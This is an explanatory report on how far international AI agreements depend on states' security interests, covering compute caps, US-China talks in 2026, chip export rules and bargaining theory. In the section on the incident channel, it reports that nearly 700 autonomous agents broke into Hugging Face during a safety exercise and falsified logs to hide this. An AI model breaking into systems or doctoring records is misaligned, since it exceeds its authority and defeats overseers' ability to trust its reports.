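# How far international AI agreements depend on satisfying states' own security interests

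## What does it mean for an AI agreement to depend on states' security interests?

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments about how they, and the companies they regulate, will develop or use artificial intelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that many existing efforts rest on voluntary pledges or broadly worded principles. Since 2023, a number of researchers have proposed stricter agreements that would limit how powerful AI systems may become. Such limits affect a state's security interest, meaning what it needs to protect its territory, its government and its power relative to rivals.

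### Why states treat AI and compute as security matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies "general-purpose" to systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike, say, a program that only plays chess. The frontier moves quickly, so a treaty that describes today's best systems may describe ordinary ones within a few years.

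Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. All three use the same chips, which matters for any agreement because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing.

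Few countries have much compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Most governments therefore depend on foreign suppliers for compute, which they increasingly want for their armed forces.

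States want AI capabilities for several security reasons. Bengio and colleagues cite company analyses indicating that groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that AI strengthens American cyber defences and autonomous weapons, and that the country's technological dominance is itself part of its national security. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Beijing had objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. An agreement could make both countries' territory and governments safer, but no wording can reconcile these two positions, because the countries cannot both gain a larger lead over each other.

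### What an agreement could restrict

Most proposals cap training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure danger. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, though the lower ones often trigger oversight rather than a ban.

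*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example, a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit is below the compute used for some existing systems.

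Under a ceiling on training compute alone, models could still become more capable as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have historically cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. After three years at that pace, a training run at the ceiling would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. Their draft therefore also restricts research aimed at more capable general-purpose models, so inspectors would have to monitor people as well as machines.

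Governments could also restrict particular military uses of AI without restricting the systems themselves. For example, they could promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They could also restrict chip exports to countries that stay outside the agreement, or use exports as an inducement. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would permit sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that the rule governing these sales could allow up to one million chips.

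### From political statement to limit on development

What a state risks by joining an agreement depends on the kind of agreement as well as its subject. A political statement records a shared view. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after a 2023 summit in Britain, named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI, but it did not require signatories to shut down any systems or admit inspectors. A government that signs such a statement risks little beyond some embarrassment if it later acts otherwise. Some governments still refuse to sign. McBride and Thierer note that China declined to join a nonbinding text on military AI.

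An incident channel is an arrangement through which governments warn and question each other when an AI system causes harm or threatens to. China and the United States agreed to set one up in September 2026, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. A government that sends a useful warning gives up information, because its rival learns that something failed and perhaps something about the system that failed. Each government can still decide what to send, and neither has to slow its AI development.

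A binding treaty takes away some of that discretion. The legal scholar Guzman (2003) argued that formal treaty status, mandatory dispute resolution and monitoring each make violating an agreement more damaging to the state that does so. These features are meant to deter violations, but a government that may one day want to break the agreement to defend itself will see them as a danger. The size of that danger depends on what the treaty requires. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, obliges its parties to take "appropriate" measures, which leaves governments plenty of discretion.

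Limits on AI development demand the most from states, because each state forgoes capability it could have built while a rival may be cheating. Both sides therefore need verification, meaning checks that the other is complying, but inspections may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. This is the transparency–security trade-off. Scher and colleagues openly accept that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and risk leaking sensitive information. McBride and Thierer think the risk of leaks alone is prohibitive, because monitoring would probably require deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which they consider states highly unlikely to grant. The choice of who verifies compliance affects both the security risk and the political chances of a scheme, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

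This ordering is only a tendency, since two governments could cap training runs through an informal understanding or sign a binding treaty that only creates a hotline. The risk to a state's security comes mainly from how much capability it gives up and how much it must reveal, and both usually grow as governments move from making statements towards accepting limits.

### Three claims about what states must get

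Scher and colleagues write that the strategic interests of the United States and China "must be accommodated". Few people would object, partly because the phrase can mean very different things.

Dependence on states' security interests can mean that each state whose participation is necessary must expect to do better inside the agreement than outside it. Under this participation claim, a state compares a deal with the no-deal outcome, which is what it expects to get if no agreement is made, and rejects the deal if it is worth less.

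It can also mean that a state will join only if the others grant its stated demands (the concession claim), or that every state with goals of its own must be satisfied, including states the agreement could do without (the unanimity claim). Good evidence for the participation claim does not establish either of these.

The concession claim is wrong when it treats a state's demand as its interest. A demand is what a state asks for in talks. It may reflect the underlying interest, a bargaining tactic, or simply the first remedy that officials thought of. LitCharts' study guide to *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook, gives a well-known example. Before the Camp David Accords of 1978, Egypt wanted all of the Sinai Peninsula back and Israel insisted on keeping part of it. No border could meet both demands. But Egypt cared about sovereignty, and Israel cared about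 keeping Egyptian troops away from its border, so Israel signed an agreement to return the whole peninsula on condition that it stay demilitarised.

An invented example shows the same thing for AI. Arden leads in AI and Brel trails. Arden proposes a cap on training runs, and Brel demands a large yearly supply of advanced chips as its price for joining. Behind the demand lies a fear that Arden will use AI to find and destroy Brel's missiles in a surprise attack; Brel's generals want the chips in order to build defences. Suppose Brel's government values the possible outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 100, like this:

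| Outcome | Value to Brel |
|---|---|
| Cap on training, with the chips | 75 |
| Cap on training, no chips, credible assurance against attack | 60 |
| No deal | 40 |
| Cap on training and nothing else | 30 |

Arden refuses to supply chips but offers the assurance, backed by inspections that Brel trusts. Brel signs because 60 is better than 40. If Arden also prefers this deal to no deal, the participation claim holds and the concession claim fails.

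If Arden had offered only the bare cap, as in the bottom row, Brel would have walked out. That refusal would have shown that Brel valued this particular offer less than no deal, but not which improvement would have been enough. Observers might well have concluded, wrongly, that Brel would sign only in return for chips.

The unanimity claim also raises the question of whose consent counts. Suppose a third state, Corva, sells chip-making machines to Brel and wants to protect that trade. Corva has an independent agenda, meaning goals that differ from those of the side it supports. Whether anyone must satisfy Corva depends on what it can do. If it can prevent or wreck a settlement it does not accept, for example by equipping secret chip factories, it is a veto player. If it tries to undermine the settlement, it is a spoiler, whether or not it succeeds. If it stays outside, on principle or to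 win better terms, it is a hold-out. A hold-out may prefer that the others sign without it, since it can benefit from the added safety while they bear the restrictions. A veto player usually lacks this option, because its refusal prevents the agreement.

### Testing the participation claim

Testing the participation claim requires evidence of what a state wanted, recorded before anyone knew whether it would sign. Without that evidence, an analyst can say that the deal must have served the state's interests if the state signed, and must have fallen short if it refused. The claim would then fit any outcome and could not explain why states sign or refuse.

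For Brel, an analyst might look at defence budgets, military plans, internal assessments and positions in earlier talks. Years of spending on hidden missile sites and hardened command posts would point to fear of attack. If the money had gone into commercial data centres instead, Brel's wish for chips would look more economic, and an assurance against attack would probably not have replaced the chips. Public statements during the talks are weaker evidence, because a government has reasons to exaggerate. Political scientists make a similar distinction between preferences and strategies. Preferences come first and rest on the costs and benefits of achieving certain outcomes, according to Wikisum's *Frieden*, a student summary of a 1999 chapter by Jeffry Frieden.

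The test also has to use the state's own expectations, which may be mistaken. Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about how good or bad the outcome would be without one. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction from unrestrained development should move governments to act, and compared with that risk, even a burdensome treaty looks worthwhile. McBride and Thierer expect that without a treaty the United States will keep its lead and its benefits, so they advise it against formally binding limits. Both arguments are compatible with the participation claim.

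### Reaching an agreement and keeping it

A state that gains by signing an AI agreement can later gain by cheating on it. Gan models this problem for a pause between two AI powers, in which each must be willing to enter and be deterred from breakout, the secret or sudden resumption of restricted development. Cooperation can hold only while the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In Gan's illustrative scenario, this condition holds for 18.9 months and then fails, because compute keeps growing while the permitted models don't improve, so a country that cheated could reach the frontier ever faster. The payoffs are assumed, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. The monitoring cost also excludes the harm to a country's security from revealing secrets to inspectors, which would make the condition harder to meet.

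Two sides may never sign a deal that both prefer to no deal if they can foresee that one of them will later gain by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, and granting a demand does not necessarily solve it. In the invented example, the chips that persuade Brel to sign could also make it easier for Brel to break out of the deal.

Treaties usually deal with changing interests by giving members a right to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the ozone agreements, and found that several let a country withdraw when extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice and warns that countries are more likely to violate a treaty that preserves too little of their sovereignty. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months, during which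 the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. These terms would protect the remaining members far better against a sudden exit, but a government that doubts the agreement will keep serving its security would have a much stronger reason never to join.

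## What do the United States and China want, and what have their talks produced?

The United States and China together hold most of the world's AI compute, so a limit on frontier AI would achieve little unless both accepted it. Their presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. By early December the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not agreed to slow AI development or to loosen controls on chips.

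### What the United States wants

American officials want above all to stay ahead of China. After the September summit Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side in talks covering AI, called keeping that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

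Export controls are the government's main tool for this. In September US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the negotiations, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. The best chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. Trump suggested in November that the more advanced Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the best available, CNA reported in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The policy lets China's compute grow while keeping it behind that of the United States. An agreement that closed the gap would defeat the policy, even if it made both countries safer in other ways.

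### What China wants

China's government wants access to foreign technology and an end to restrictions it regards as containment. In January 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). In April 2026, after Washington accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories, Guo told the United States to stop "technological coercion" (CGTN, *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson*, 2026).

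Beijing's demand for access may be a poor guide to its underlying interest. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy, while they tried to build their own chip industry. Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. A government that wanted as much compute as possible, as soon as possible, would presumably encourage the purchases. The low number of orders makes more sense if Beijing is afraid of depending on a supplier that can cut it off. If so, an offer of more American chips would be worth less to it than its protests suggest.

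The evidence for this reading is thin. Bessent has a political interest in showing that the controls cost American companies little, and buyers may dislike paying for a second-tier chip. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, enough that the US government wrote a rule to stop them.

Beijing supports international governance of AI in general terms. In June 2026 its Foreign Ministry objected to AI being "dominated by contest and rivalry" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*). China has also promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi said around the September summit that AI must always remain under human control (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). China could hold all of these positions and still develop AI as fast as possible.

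### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow frontier AI development so that safety measures could keep up. NDTV Profit reported that he proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards among the leading developers and more international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the broad idea. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on alleged distillation by Chinese laboratories (training their models on the outputs of American ones).

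China's Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the same newspaper, quoted a Chinese telecoms analyst, Ma Jihua, who thought American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going.

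This refusal does not settle whether China would accept a slowdown. Amodei's package asked China both to cooperate on safety and to accept tighter restrictions on its chips, so Beijing could object to the restrictions whatever it thought of the cooperation. In this respect, the refusal resembles Brel's rejection of the bare cap in the invented example. Nobody is known to have offered Beijing a slowdown that bound both countries equally and left out the export controls. Amodei acknowledged a gap in his plan when he told CBS News, as Qi relates, that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

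Washington was no keener to slow AI development. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Trump asked American companies not to slow down, and before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position, which seems to be true at least on the pace of development.

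### How large the gap is

The size of the American lead depends heavily on what one measures, and some of the people who estimate it have a stake in the answer.

| Measure | Estimate | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Performance gap between the best American and Chinese models | 2.7% | Stanford HAI's 2026 index, as cited by Qi |
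| American lead in AI overall | One to two years | Trump, September 2026 |
| American lead in chips | "Probably many years" | Bessent, November 2026 |

The first two rows can both be true. Test scores compare finished models, while compute affects how many models a country can train, how quickly it can build the next generation and how many users it can serve. A score difference of 2.7% also can't be converted into months. Qi quotes the bank JPMorgan's judgment that two Chinese models released in summer 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier, although the United States still led. A Chinese state newspaper has reason to stress how small the gap is, and an American president how large.

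Beliefs about the gap affect the talks even when they are wrong. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, the American broadcaster VOA reported. He thinks this complicates any talks on cooperation. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, which China hopes to erase and the American government expects to keep without a freeze.

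### From Geneva to the Washington summit

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024 in Geneva. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In May 2026, Trump visited Beijing and the two presidents agreed to launch intergovernmental talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington advertised a set of practical deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine of "strategic stability". Liu calls this a "mutually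 useful ambiguity". Each government could present the result at home as a success without settling what the other was supposed to do.

Two economic officials, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, discussed AI on 20 September during trade talks in New York, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Greer noted that most governments have no AI department, so foreign governments often do not know whom to call. Giving trade negotiators responsibility for AI solves that for the moment. It also means the same officials negotiate AI safety, tariffs and rare earths, which makes it easier for either side to trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

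At the Washington summit a few days later, the presidents established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create the incident channel. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two governments' statements matched closely this time, except that the American one used Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

Neither government has said much about how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each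 other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

Recent accidents show why both countries might want such a channel. In one case that VOA describes, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have suspected an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would currently convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A working channel would reduce the danger of retaliation for an accident. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect what they share.

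Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models before release. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Existing controls covered the sale of chips to Chinese companies but were less clear on whether those companies could use the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre. The department had earlier advised that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity as a service, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

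A US rule now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. That is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the operator later starts renting them to such companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

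If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, 750 chips need about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A training run a hundred times larger would take more than ten years. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips from one data centre, without a licence, to train a modest model, but it can't train a much larger one there in a useful time.

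The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees an unusually high risk of diversion (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

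### The Shenzhen understanding and the approach to Miami

The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead on 19 November in a friendly mood. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control. CNA noted that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned chips.

Bessent disclosed the main result on AI in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have not explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement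 is enough or how anyone would check compliance.

These gaps affect how much the understanding would restrict each country's military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. Requiring a human to review each AI recommendation would slow those decisions, but requiring a commander to approve only the start of a campaign would hardly slow them, since AI could still propose the plan and pick the targets. The wording Bessent reported would fit either rule. He stressed that the understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

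In Shenzhen Trump also told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' briefing, lists AI regulation on the agenda alongside trade and Taiwan. It also reports that China will require export licences for certain walking robots and their key components and software from 29 December, with restrictions on selected AI products expected to follow. This gives Beijing technology controls of its own that it could offer to relax. Several parts of the two countries' trade truce expire on 10 January 2027, so the negotiators have more urgent business than AI.

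### What China accepted without access to chips

China joined the dialogue, agreed to the incident channel and, if Bessent's account is right, accepted the understanding on military decisions. It did this even though the United States had refused to discuss the best chips and had just made them harder to rent. This counts against the concession claim, at least for agreements that require this little, because a state can accept a useful agreement even when its main demand has not been met.

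The September summit that produced the incident channel also extended the trade truce by two months and advanced a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Beijing may have valued that package as a whole and treated the AI items as an easy way to keep relations warm. In that case, China did receive concessions, but on trade rather than AI.

The participation claim fits the record well. Each government accepted arrangements that barely affected its AI capabilities, and neither accepted a limit on chips or the pace of development. Statements from before the meetings also support the claim. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI as it was, and China has complained about export controls for years.

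Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than these statements. The November rule may reduce American companies' sales and endanger the trade truce, so it suggests that Washington does value its lead. China's reluctance to buy H200s, if Bessent describes it correctly, means giving up compute now for independence later. But the public record shows no formal proposal from either government to limit frontier AI, so the talks cannot show what China would want in return for accepting a limit, or whether the United States would accept one on any terms.

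The unanimity claim has hardly been tested, because two governments can set up a hotline without anyone else's consent. A limit on compute would be harder for two governments to arrange alone. The November rule already depends on data-centre operators in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere to find out who owns their customers.

### Other reasons for the lack of limits

Domestic politics probably explains some of the American position on chips. The Commerce Department, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, amid scrutiny of alleged chip smuggling to China. Four days before the rule, the chairmen of three House committees had called for adding four technology-control measures to the annual defence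 bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

The Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, are also likely to press for strict controls, an analyst at the International Crisis Group said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. An agreement needs both countries, and Congress could block the US side even if the president wanted to trade chips for restraint.

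Politics explains less about the pace of development, because the White House itself refused to slow down. Some members of Congress do want a slowdown, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Trump's view of the danger may matter more here. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. Someone who believes that would find having no deal attractive, and a treaty would have to offer a lot to be preferable. But disbelief in the danger can't fully explain why both governments rejected the slowdown, because Xi speaks about the risks far more readily than Trump does.

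Confidence in the American lead seems to make talks with China easier to approve, while giving Trump little reason to stop the AI race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the news agency AFP that this confidence gives Trump more room to approve talks, but Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If the gap closed, Washington might find a mutual limit more attractive because it would have less of a lead to give up, but a worried president might equally tighten export controls and break off the talks.

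## Why must an agreement be worth more to each state than having none?

Neither the United States nor China has formally proposed a limit on frontier AI. This may mean that no limit would be acceptable to both, because at least one of them expects to do better without one. But political scientists who study war are wary of this inference, since rivals often fail to reach deals that both would prefer to no deal.

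### Why conflict leaves room for a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that war is costly and both sides know this in advance. Whatever a war would settle, both would do better to agree on the same outcome without fighting. In his example, two parties divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. The $40 they save by not fighting is the surplus, the total value that an agreement saves compared with no deal.

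More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses of c_A on A and c_B on B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. A prefers any share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + c_B. These limits are c_A + c_B apart, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting causes any losses.

This result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide what is in dispute. Fearon thought that states could usually divide it by adding payments or linking it to other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that states can still make a deal even when the prize is indivisible. They could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the fighting, but the loser might not accept the result.

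Building weapons raises the same puzzle as war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that armed forces consumed about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. Rivals could instead agree on the terms that an arms race would eventually force on them and keep the money. An AI race may waste less than an ordinary arms race, because companies can sell much of what they build. Leaders who see little danger in AI, as Trump does, will also see little to gain from stopping the race, while those who fear a catastrophe will see a great deal.

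In the theory, a state may also accept less than it demands. In a simple version of Powell's model, a state has probability p of winning a war that would destroy a fraction d of the territory. It will settle for a share of p(1 − d), which is 48% if p is 0.6 and d is 0.2. The state might demand 60%, or everything, but its rival only has to offer slightly more than 48%. The rival then keeps almost 52%, compared with the 32% it could expect from fighting.

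### How information and power can block a deal

Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might miss a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. One is that leaders have private information and an incentive to mislead each other about it. In the $100 example, if each party is certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

Telling each other the truth may not help states reach an agreement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia refused to make concessions to Japan because it believed it was much stronger. Japan had better intelligence and knew the odds were closer. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan. A government with a secret AI capability would face the same difficulty, since a convincing demonstration might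 help its rival copy or counter it.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that if uncertainty causes wars, explaining why a particular war happened is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. By the same reasoning, the collapse of one round of AI talks would be weak evidence that there was no deal that both countries preferred to having none.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which one side may later gain by breaking the deal. Powell worked out how fast power has to shift for this problem to cause a conflict. In his model, two states share a benefit worth 1 in each period, and each period counts for slightly less than the one before. If each counts for 98% as much, for example, the benefits from all periods together are worth 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50.

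Suppose a rising state and a declining state are dividing benefits worth 50. By fighting now, the rising state could secure 26 and the declining state 20, which leaves a surplus of 4 if they avoid war. To prevent an attack, the rising state must offer its rival at least 20. It can hand over this period's entire benefit of 1 and promise a share of future benefits, but the declining state won't believe a promise that leaves the rising state with less than it could later take by force. If the amount the rising state could take jumps to 35 in the next period, the most it can credibly offer is 1 + 0.98 × (50 − 35) = 15.7. That is less than the 20 the declining state could secure by fighting, so the declining state attacks now.

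Writing M₁ and M₂ for what the rising and declining states could secure by fighting, Powell's condition for bargaining to fail is:

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > 1/(1 − δ) − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

Here δ is the discount factor, 0.98 in the example. The left side is the shift in power over one period, and the right side is the surplus. With these numbers, bargaining fails if the rising state's M₁ exceeds about 30.6 in the next period. A shift of the same size spread over many periods might not cause bargaining to fail, because each step could be smaller than the surplus.

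If a new AI system could quickly give one country a decisive military advantage over another, the weaker country would have little reason to trust the stronger one's promises about how it would behave afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether AI will shift power that fast. A working limit on development would reduce the problem by slowing the shift, but the two countries would still need a way to enforce the limit.

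Better information doesn't always make a deal more likely, because some rivals would fight even if they understood each other perfectly. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which made larger and larger concessions to Germany while it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler. As it learned more, it became convinced that satisfying him would take more than it was willing to give.

### Why a lasting agreement is harder to negotiate

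Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have a reason to argue longer over the terms of a deal, because whoever gets the better terms will enjoy them for longer. Many scholars had argued that a long future makes cooperation easier because each state can punish the other later for cheating, and Fearon agreed that it helps states to enforce a deal.

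In one bargaining model, two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better, so each waits for the other to give in. While they wait, they go without the benefits of cooperation. A state that loses less from having no deal can wait longer and is more likely to get its way. In one example, a state is 20% better off getting its preferred deal than giving in. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time in the slowest version of the model. If leaders care more about the future and discount it by 5%, the same formula gives about 39%.

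If states can propose compromises, however, some models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays. Fearon claimed only that a long future sometimes causes a stalemate.

This is an argument for starting with a short AI agreement. Governments might accept imperfect terms for a one-year pause more readily than for a permanent treaty, because the terms would bind them for less time. But a short pause would be harder to enforce, because each side would have less future cooperation to lose. Tingley, a political scientist who studies bargaining between rivals, adds that longer time horizons can make conflict more likely when bargaining power is shifting, because the side that expects to weaken has more to lose by waiting.

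Fearon also expected states to bargain seriously only where they think they can monitor and enforce the result. Otherwise, they might discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting fits the description of a vague agreement made for political reasons, since it has no published text and no known means of verification. But two governments that saw little danger in military AI might have reached a similar understanding.

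### What it takes to deter cheating

Coe and Vaynman built a model to show when an arms control deal can survive the temptation to cheat. One state (Arden in the earlier invented example) monitors, and the other (Brel) might secretly build arms. In an appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, as the United States and China can, and the main results still hold.

In each period, Arden either offers Brel terms for settling their disputes or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. If Arden makes an offer, Brel decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept. If it accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming. An attempt to arm may fail, in which case Brel has to pay again to keep trying. Arden may detect a failed attempt, but it never accuses Brel falsely. Everyone sees a successful attempt immediately.

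Without a deal, Brel arms whenever it gets the chance, because stronger arms would force Arden to offer better terms. Arden either tolerates this or responds with arms or force. In a deal, Brel agrees not to arm and Arden gives it better terms in return. If Arden catches Brel cheating, the deal ends. A deal without inspections can hold if and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
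|---|---|
| δ | How much the next period counts compared with this one, from 0 to 1 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds |
| τ | Chance that Arden detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded |
| k | Cost to Brel of one period of arming |
| S | Surplus: the total value of peace, 1/(1 − δ), minus what the two states would get if the deal collapsed |
| W | What Brel can expect once it has the new arms |
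| V | What Brel can expect if Arden catches it and the deal collapses |

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt succeeds with probability λ, in which case Brel gains W − V, discounted slightly because the gain comes in the next period. Brel loses k whether or not the attempt succeeds.

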